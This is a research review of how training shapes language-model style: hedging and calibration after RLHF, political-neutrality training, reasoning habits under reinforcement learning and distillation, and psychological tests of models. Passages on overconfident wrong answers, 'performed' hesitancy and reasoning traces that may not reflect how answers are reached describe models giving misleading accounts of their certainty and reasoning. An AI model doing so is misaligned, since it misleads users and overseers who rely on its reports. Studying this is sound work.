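Early chat models seldom expressed doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. That is not very surprising, because students don't usually say how sure they are on multiple-choice exams either. But when the prompts asked for a certainty level, step-by-step reasoning or both, the models expressed certainty more often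 than doubt (in 20% of answers, compared with 14%). Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

Leaving out a hedge affects whether readers rely on an answer. In a small experiment, people saw only the start of an answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements like "I'm certain".

Zhou and colleagues traced the pattern to RLHF. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, as did a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had not been through RLHF. The RLHF versions expressed certainty more often than doubt. An open reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap as large as the one between plain and doubtful openings would mean that the plain one wins 99.7% of the time.

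Human raters penalised doubt much less than the reward model did. In the preference data used to train it, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have favoured plain statements over both. The texts also differed in content, and people who hedge may know less, so raters may not have been reacting to the wording. The reward model's test questions were about capital cities, where a hedge adds little to a correct answer.

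Preference training can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, before and after DPO on an AI judge's preferences. Across three tests for hallucinations, such as objects that aren't in the picture, "seems to be" and its variants rose from 100 uses to 407, and "appears to be" and its variants from 798 to 1,681. A judge that penalizes such mistakes may well prefer "appears to be a dog" to "is a dog".

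AI judges don't always reward caution, though. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models reviewed scientific papers that had been rewritten to sound more or less confident. All three gave lower scores when hedges were added to the confident versions, but also when emphatic words were added to the cautious ones, so they may have been penalizing an inconsistent tone. The effect of preference training on hedging probably depends on the judge and the task.

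### Hedges in human and model text

Few studies have counted hedging words in matched human and model writing, and in most of them the models hedged less. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics. The students used 21.25 hedges per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 7.46, or about eleven and four in a 500-word essay. GPT-4 also used fewer emphatic words (3.05 per 1,000 compared with 9.88), so its essays were flatter rather than more forceful.

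The prompt specified "a persuasive writing style", which may have discouraged GPT-4 from hedging. The students may also be an unusual baseline, because they marked their opinions and degree of certainty more often than writers of published research articles do.

Studies of conversation give similar results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged less than people paid to persuade quiz takers. In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), a Llama model hedged slightly less than human facilitators in the same role.

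The main exception concerns mental health. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that three models used more hedge words than therapists did when answering the same questions. The models' answers were also longer, which alone would raise the number of hedges per answer. Caution is also easier to justify when answering a stranger's question about depression than when writing an essay about the lottery.

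The results also depend on which words are counted. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes genuine signs of uncertainty from "performed" ones, which display hesitancy with little actual uncertainty behind it. Performed signs were about twice as dense in model text as in text by either human experts or non-experts. Models could therefore sound evasive even if they use fewer hedges overall.

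Comparisons between a base model and its own tuned version are even rarer. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked models to include one expression of confidence or doubt with each answer. Base models produced far fewer of these expressions than tuned models did. This doesn't contradict the older result from GPT-3 and Llama 2, because base models may have failed to follow the instruction, and the count combines expressions of certainty with expressions of doubt.

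### Does the confidence match?

A hedge is useful only if it appears when the model is unsure. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested this on 16 models. For each answer, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and used the level of agreement as a measure of the model's confidence. An AI judge rated how decisive the wording of each claim was, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is

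faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

and the overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, since its wording fits perfectly when it is sure and not at all when it has no confidence. A model that always sounds half-sure would get about 0.75, so 0.5 is a poor score.

With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost fully decisive even when their answers conflicted. The table shows scores for the model versions that help separate the effects of training, with an ordinary prompt and with the best of several prompts for each dataset.

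| Model version | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained by Meta | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues conclude that Tülu improves with each stage of training, but it does so only with the best prompts. With an ordinary prompt, its score stays flat and then falls slightly. Tülu and Meta's assistant share a base model, yet one scored below it and the other above it. The differences are small, but they suggest that the post-training recipe matters more than whether a model has been post-trained. The problem persists in newer models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports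 typical scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models.

Consistency is not accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times. Calibration requires a comparison with the truth, which is easier if the model states its confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

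The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of the single human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing and reporting honest confidence in their guesses, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367. But the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence gets 0.16, while one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% gets about 0.05. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident is more informative here. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident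 on all four kinds of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from well-known books.

Different companies' models also differed widely in other recent tests. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

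Reasoning models may be better at telling easy questions from hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a model that always overstates its accuracy by 20 points can still have a correlation of 1. The two groups also differed in ways other than reasoning training. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

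Some evidence suggests that post-training causes overconfidence. All the reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favoured answers with high stated confidence, and models trained with RLHF were overconfident on all the datasets. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted the errors it classed as confident at successive stages of a Tülu 3 model's training. There were 63 in the base model, 258 after imitation training (SFT) and 621 after preference training (DPO), a rise from 0.28% to 2.79%. Preference training added the most of these errors, but imitation training had already quadrupled the number. The count would also rise if a model became more confident in all its answers, right or wrong, so it is more direct evidence of a loss of caution than of a loss of calibration.

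### Staying neutral on contested questions

Developers openly train models to be politically neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching written traits. One trait is answering questions so that nobody can identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving personal opinions. Anthropic has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, and it also puts instructions about even-handedness in Claude's system prompt.

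OpenAI's policy is similar. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test based on the company's Model Spec, with about 500 questions written from different political positions. An AI grader marks an answer down if the model presents a political opinion as its own, covers only one side without being asked to, or refuses without a valid reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. When bias appeared, it often took the form of a personal opinion, so the training doesn't always succeed.

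Companies also have a political reason to care about neutrality. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of the US government.

Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions. An AI grader judged whether each model helped both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model can score high without hedging by writing a forceful essay for each side. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, the highest share of the six, and refused 5% of requests. Many of the prompts asked for a one-sided argument, and someone who asks for that may not want a counterargument.

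Graders apply different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The experts in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) are stricter and count a refusal to argue a requested position as a failure of neutrality. They expect balance mainly on questions about what people or governments should do.

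Few independent studies count how often models decline to take a side. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reuses Anthropic's grading instructions to compare answers in different languages, but its hedging score combines opposing arguments, expressions of uncertainty and caveats. A high score could therefore mean the model gave both sides, or that it argued for one side and sounded unsure.

Stray, Yang and Luo (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked instead whether people on both sides of an issue approve of an answer. They collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 participants on 20 issues. Some answers won high approval from both sides, but the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. A model can thus favour one side through its choice of arguments or wording without stating an opinion.

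### Preference training or written policy?

Written policy and reward training work together to encourage political neutrality, since Anthropic's written traits determine which answers it rewards in training. Neither company's evaluation compares a model with and without these measures, so the size of each contribution is unknown. But developers broadly want models to hedge on political topics by default, even if the models sometimes fall short.

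Training mostly doesn't make models hedge in factual answers, where they express too little doubt. Preference training probably contributed to this, although the LLaVA experiment shows that it can have the opposite effect with a different judge. Calibration varies too much between models to support a single conclusion, since GPT-5.6-sol was far too confident and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly too cautious. Differences that large would be hard to explain if preference training pushed every model equally towards overconfidence.

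## Does the style extend to reasoning?

If reasoning models habitually divide a problem into parts while they work on it, the assistant style may extend to their reasoning as well as the layout of their answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't grade the steps, but it can favour some of them, because steps that often lead to right answers are rewarded more.

### Four moves in a number game

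Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four techniques that skilled human problem solvers use. Verification means checking an intermediate result, and backtracking means abandoning an approach that has failed. Subgoal setting divides a problem into smaller ones. Backward chaining starts from the goal and works out what would have to be true to reach it. All four differ from plain forward chaining, in which each step follows from what is already known.

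Researchers trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did. During training, Qwen's scores rose as it verified and backtracked more.

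To test whether the moves caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they contained the moves. Filler text of the same length didn't help, so longer output alone didn't explain the improvement.

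After Llama had learned all four moves, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. On the game Countdown, then, training selected against decomposition, the move that looks most like the assistant style. This may simply be because trying combinations and checking them works better than planning in that game. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other moves.

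The moves can also come from earlier training. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four moves, and Llama then improved about as much as Qwen did. A control version trained on similar text with few of the moves improved little, so the moves probably made the difference. This was not quite ordinary pretraining, because another model had rewritten both sets of text as questions, thoughts and answers.

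Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of such remarks would suggest that it was checking less, but it may only have stopped describing its checks. The same problem affects most of the evidence on reasoning habits, because researchers usually identify those habits from the wording of the output.

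### Do other tasks favour the same moves?

On competition mathematics, reinforcement learning seems to increase decomposition a little. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on a general-purpose reasoning model, classified the steps in its traces before and after this training. Verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of steps, backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%, and subgoal setting from 0.5% to 1.4%. About five in six steps still involved neither these moves nor backward chaining. The report acknowledges that such counts don't establish a causal mechanism.

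*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a training method that explores more widely, found a similar increase in decomposition among correct solutions, and in explicit statements of a problem's constraints. Proof by contradiction was extremely rare in the starting model and stayed rare after ordinary reinforcement learning, but it became much more common when the new method made the model explore unlikely branches. Ordinary training evidently failed to reinforce this valid move because the model rarely tried it. Training can't reward a move that never appears, which also limits the selection argument about lists.

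Totals can also be misleading. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared three versions of a model on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left total backtracking about the same but moved it towards problems the model could solve. Fine-tuning on example solutions made the traces longer, at 8,361 tokens on average compared with 7,148, but reduced backtracking.

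Imitation can have the opposite effect with different examples. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a base model's programming solutions contained no backtracking phrases, such as "hold on" or "let me recheck", but these phrases appeared in its correct solutions after ten steps of fine-tuning on reasoning traces. A theoretical paper, *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), suggests why the examples matter. An expert's finished solution contains no dead ends, so a model that imitates it never sees how to leave one. In the paper's mathematical setting, this model needs exponentially more time to reach a target than a model trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model's traces include dead ends, and fine-tuning another model on them teaches it how to leave dead ends too.

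In these comparisons, reinforcement learning increases verification more consistently than it does other reasoning behaviors. The evidence on decomposition is mixed, and backtracking depends on the task and the examples.

### New moves, or old ones more often?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason in new ways. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. They use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

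Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 6%. With 128 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the average for 128 attempts falls to 50%.

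Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but untrained ones caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

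Yue and colleagues also found that a base model gave high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, which suggests that the reasoning was already available to the base model. This finding is more direct evidence about reasoning than pass@k, which counts only right answers, but it comes from two problems. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

Several papers qualify or reject the conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can increase reasoning capacity when training follows a curriculum. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that models seem to combine simple skills into complex new ones on artificial tasks. According to a review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a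 model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. It compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's responses to 120 competition problems with those of a version trained directly by reinforcement learning. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model in 3.2, usually with "Alright, I have this problem". The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the style of the reasoning traces and made it less varied, without any human rater.

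To find out which changes mattered, Zhang and colleagues altered the base model's text while it was writing.

| How the response was written | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the trained model's word wherever their first choices differed | 18.4% |
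| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The two models' first choices of word differed at only about 4% of positions, but using the trained model's words at those positions recovered 90% of the improvement. In successful responses to the hardest problems, most of the borrowed words were ordinary vocabulary, and about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" mechanically made results worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. So saying "Wait", the most visible habit in these traces, explains little of the improvement by itself, and pausing seems to help only when there is something to reconsider. However, the tests with inserted words used only one small model and a few simple rules.

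The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with about 61% for either model alone. This shows that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@k suggests, though Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new reasoning.

The question of style doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. A model that used to check its work rarely and now checks it constantly has changed its style, even if it could always check. So Yue and colleagues' account, in which training only changes how often a model does things it could already do, describes a change of style rather than ability.

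### Models and people thinking aloud

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of reasoning habits. It draws 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including decomposition, verification and awareness of one's own limits. GPT-4.1 then scored each element from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) in 192,212 traces from 18 models.

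Most of the 16 text models used at least 25 of the 28 elements, and the elements' order by frequency was nearly the same across models, with a correlation of 0.92. Logical coherence, step-by-step order and forward chaining were among the most common elements in every model. This is some of the best evidence for a shared manner of reasoning, but more than half of the 16 models were DeepSeek-R1 or had learned from its traces, directly or indirectly, and any coherent solution needs some of these elements.

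The human comparison used 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems that needed no special knowledge. Fifteen of the models each solved the same 30 problems. Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, usually more densely. The table gives average scores, adjusted for length, for four of these elements.

| Move | People, all answers | Models, all answers | People, right answers | Models, right answers |
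|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 1.62 |
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Verification | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Part of the gap exists because the models were right more often, and correct answers contain more of most elements. Among correct answers, the difference in forward chaining is small, but decomposition is still clearly more prominent in the models' traces. People may also decompose problems without mentioning it, since speakers tend to skip steps they know well.

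One problem concerned a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A human participant and Olmo 3 both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant talked about why slow replies hurt and what timely texting meant to them. Olmo started by "breaking down the situation the user described", as an outside observer, and used 744 words, compared with the participant's 285. That sounds a lot like the assistant style, although Li and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration.

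Models also tended to start building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was. Forward chaining came first more often than any other element, in 36% of their traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on problems that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy. Successful traces on those problems were more likely to begin by picking out the relevant features. With the washing machine, that would mean asking whether the owner can manage without one for a week before comparing prices. But on simple story problems, the most successful pattern began with forward chaining for both people and models.

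The clearest difference between people and models appeared on ill-structured problems, which have vague goals and no fixed method. People kept track of their goals slightly more on these than on well-structured problems (by 0.09) and referred more to their own limits (by 0.11). Models did both less, by 0.39 and 0.16. They also verified steps and evaluated their progress much less, while people did so about equally on both types of problem. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves on problems whose answers could be checked during training, and do it less elsewhere.

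Next, they tried to change these habits. For each type of problem, they worked out the pattern most associated with success and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions. With these instructions, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on one type of these, dilemmas. The five weakest lost 3.6 points across all types. If the gains are real, the strong models could already reason in the more successful way but didn't by default, which again looks more like style than ability.

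For problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 graded each response against a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Some of the gain may come from answers that resembled Claude's more closely. The same models gained 5.9 points on well-structured problems, where this is less of a concern.

Comparing models with people can't show what training did. All 16 text models had already been through reasoning training, and Li and colleagues didn't include versions from before that training. The models' neglect of self-monitoring on dilemmas might come from checkable rewards, as Li and colleagues suggest, or from the pretraining text, where writers rarely describe how they kept track of their own thinking.

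### Learning to reason from another model

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's reasoning traces, could spread one company's reasoning habits across the industry. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) turns each trace into a tree of partial solutions and records how the model moves between them. It finds that distilled models inherit their teachers' behaviour, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour suits the task.

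Their work also shows how much teachers' reasoning can differ. Asked to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, three models gave the same solution, (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta both went straight to it; Grok then checked it and Claude didn't. DeepSeek-R1 tried several routes and backtracked. A student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would therefore learn a different style of reasoning from one distilled from Claude, even if both teachers were always right.

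A model trained on another model's solutions seems to learn largely the manner of reasoning. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a Qwen3 model write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained one set of models on the 22,222 right solutions and another on the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones. The result resembles the effect of priming Llama with wrong answers. However, a single arithmetic slip can make a solution wrong, so the wrong set still contained a great deal of correct mathematics.

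Habits can appear in a model's actions as well as its text. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 18 models that used software tools to handle customer requests. To cancel a flight, for example, every model must call the cancellation tool, but looking up the booking first is optional. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of such optional choices, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did (81.0%) and well above GPT-5 (71.3%). This doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's output, but distillation can produce this kind of resemblance. In a separate controlled experiment, it made a student model's tool use more like its teacher's and less like another model's.

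A distilled model may learn how its teacher reasons without learning when to reason that way. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement. For DeepSeek-R1 the correlation was 0.64, so it generally wrote more on problems that took people longer. Six models distilled from R1 averaged 0.53 before distillation, when they had been instruction-tuned but not trained on R1's traces, and 0.34 afterwards.

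The distilled models' overall distribution of effort was close to the teacher's, but they applied it to different problems. This would make the result consistent with ReJump, which averages behaviour over whole tasks and so can find the right habits in a model that uses them at the wrong moments. It also fits the finding that inserting "Wait" according to a rule does harm.

Hu and colleagues explain the weaker correlation by a "Linear Inflation Law", under which students multiply their old output length by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. That can't be the whole explanation. They correlated the logarithms of length and time, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to the logarithm of each length, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The students must have lengthened some answers much more than others for the correlation to fall from 0.53 to 0.34. The 2.44 figure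 comes from comparing averages between models, so it is weak evidence about individual problems.

Distillation still raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 90.0%. DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger than any of its students, so comparing them with it does not separate the effect of imitation from the effect of size.

### Does a trace show how a model thinks?

All this evidence rests on the assumption that the trace is a record of thinking. This holds only if the answer depends on the trace and the trace describes the process that produces the answer. A trace can meet the first condition but not the second, just as a rhyme can reliably help a student remember a formula without describing how she derived it.

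One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning trace short at different points and see how the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer with 90% probability before the first step and after the last, the steps made little difference. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) applied this test to models during training. When only the final answer earned a reward, the answers could depend little on the written reasoning. Fine-tuning on expert traces before this training made the answers depend on it more.

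The written steps matter on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues nearly doubled a base model's accuracy by changing 4% of its words, and Olmo 3's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 18 points when Karouzos and colleagues removed its reasoning. The truncation test may give low scores on easy questions because a model can answer them without writing out steps. So how much a model depends on its written steps probably varies with the difficulty of the problem as well as the model's training.

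It is harder to establish whether the steps a model writes describe its reasoning process. In Li and colleagues' human recordings, logical coherence scored 77% higher when the answer was right, so people whose reasoning was confused usually sounded that way. The models' traces were nearly as coherent when the answer was wrong. A well-ordered trace is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. The models' verification scores were more informative, at 0.79 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones.

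Researchers disagree even about what the length of a reasoning trace indicates. Hu and colleagues describe one group that thinks length may mostly give an appearance of effort, and another that found it tracks real differences in difficulty after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' own results suggest that both groups could be right about different models, because length is more meaningful in DeepSeek-R1 than in the models distilled from it.

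Li and colleagues propose testing one kind of step at a time, for example by changing the result of a check and seeing whether the answer changes too. This is like changing the repair price in the washing-machine question, but the researcher alters a step in the trace instead of a fact in the prompt. If the answer never changes, the model wrote the check but didn't use it to reach the answer. Until researchers test decomposition this way, the models' high scores for it are stronger evidence of how they write their reasoning than of how they reason.

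### A before-and-after test

Li and colleagues also suggest applying their 28 elements to successive versions of one model. Olmo 3 is a good candidate, because they have already analysed its finished reasoning models and its earlier versions are public. Researchers could give the model the same problems, with the same worked examples in the prompt, before midtraining (which already includes reasoning traces), after midtraining, and after each stage of post-training.

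The comparison should cover dilemmas and everyday decisions as well as mathematics, and it should compare correct answers only with other correct answers, so that a gain in accuracy isn't mistaken for a change in style. It would also need at least one base model from another developer, given the same training, and a second round of training on a different kind of task.

If reasoning training selects for one general style, base models with different habits should end up with a similar mix of moves whichever task they train on, and should keep that mix on problems where it doesn't help. If training only rewards what works, models trained on Countdown should verify and backtrack more, as Gandhi and colleagues found, while models trained on planning problems should break problems into smaller parts more often. If the habits come from pretraining, the differences between base models should survive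 reasoning training. Altering individual reasoning steps at each stage of training would show whether the moves had started to influence the answers or had only become more common in the text.

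## What psychological tests show

A reasoning trace is a long piece of prose, so a writing habit can easily be mistaken for a habit of thought. In many psychological tests, the model answers only with a number from 1 to 5 or a choice between two words, which leaves no room for headings or remarks like "Wait". These tests give conflicting results on whether models think analytically or holistically. But a much larger comparison with human choices suggests that post-training changes models' answers as well as their prose.

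### Describing a style and showing one

The Need for Cognition scale is a self-report questionnaire that measures how much someone enjoys thinking. It includes the statement "I would prefer complex to simple problems". *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, uses a version in which strong agreement with this statement scores 5 and strong disagreement scores 1. The scoring is reversed for "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Someone who strongly agrees with both statements therefore averages 3, so a habit of agreeing isn't mistaken for enjoying thinking.

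The Rational-Experiential Inventory, Epstein's questionnaire on the two modes of thinking, works in much the same way. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a version with 20 statements about each mode, so scores on each scale range from 20 to 100.

People can show their cognitive style in a task without having to describe it. In the triad task, they choose which two of three items go together, such as a rabbit, a dog and a carrot. In a version with words, pairing "trains" with "buses" counts as analytic and pairing "trains" with "tracks" counts as holistic. Neither answer is wrong, so the choice is a reasonable sign of style.

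Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have right answers, to find out whether people check their first thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The score also depends on arithmetic skill, though, and a language model may have learned the answer to such a famous question from the web.

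In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models both kinds of test. On the Rational-Experiential Inventory, the models consistently preferred rational to intuitive thinking, and this preference was much stronger in GPT-4o and two large Qwen models than in people. All the models except GPT-4 also scored higher than people on intuitive thinking. High scores on both are possible in principle because Epstein treated the two modes as independent, but a model that agrees with most statements about itself would also be expected to produce this result.

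Answers to a questionnaire about decision-making point to the second explanation, a tendency to say yes. All the models rated themselves as more rational than people rate themselves, but most of them, especially the newer ones, also described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. A tendency to choose answers that look good can't explain all of these results, because the last three traits are hardly flattering.

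The models' self-descriptions also match other results poorly. GPT-4o scored high on preference for rational thinking in one questionnaire but lower than people on need for cognition in another. Advanced models did better than people on the Cognitive Reflection Test but worse on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. The reasoning results are weaker evidence of a mismatch, because someone can prefer careful reasoning and be bad at it. A fairer test would check whether models that describe themselves as rational choose a more deliberate approach when a quick one would work equally well. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the questionnaires may have been in the models' training data.

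### Holistic or analytic?

*The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early study, concluded that ChatGPT was a holistic thinker. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 24-item questionnaire on which higher scores, up to 7, mean more holistic thinking. GPT-3.5 averaged 5.35 and GPT-4 averaged 5.01, compared with 4.87 for people. The gap between GPT-4 and people is less than a third of the standard deviation among people. It was statistically highly significant because the researchers ran the model ten times, got nearly the same score each time, and treated the runs as ten separate people.

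The triad task gave a clearer result. GPT-3.5 chose the relational pairing 87% of the time and GPT-4 85%, both higher than the averages for most Chinese provinces. On a third test, however, GPT-3.5 scored 6.98 out of 7 for seeing itself as independent of others and 5.85 for seeing itself as bound up with them. Both scores were well above the human averages of 4.73 and 4.81, so it again seems to have agreed with the statements regardless of their content.

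Atari, Xue and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year in *Which Humans?*. They found that models performed cognitive tasks most like people from Western, educated and rich societies, and less like people from societies that differed more from these (r = −0.70).

The style may depend on the language of the prompt, which would reconcile such results. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT the same tests in English and Chinese, then repeated them with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models were more analytic in English and more holistic in Chinese. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the models judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or circumstances, solved logic puzzles, and estimated how likely things were to change. The researchers also counted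 giving a range instead of a single answer as holistic.

The difference also affected advice. When asked to choose a slogan for an insurance company, GPT tended to choose one about "your future" in English and one about "your family's future" in Chinese. When the researchers told the models in English to answer as a Chinese person, the answers became more like those given in Chinese.

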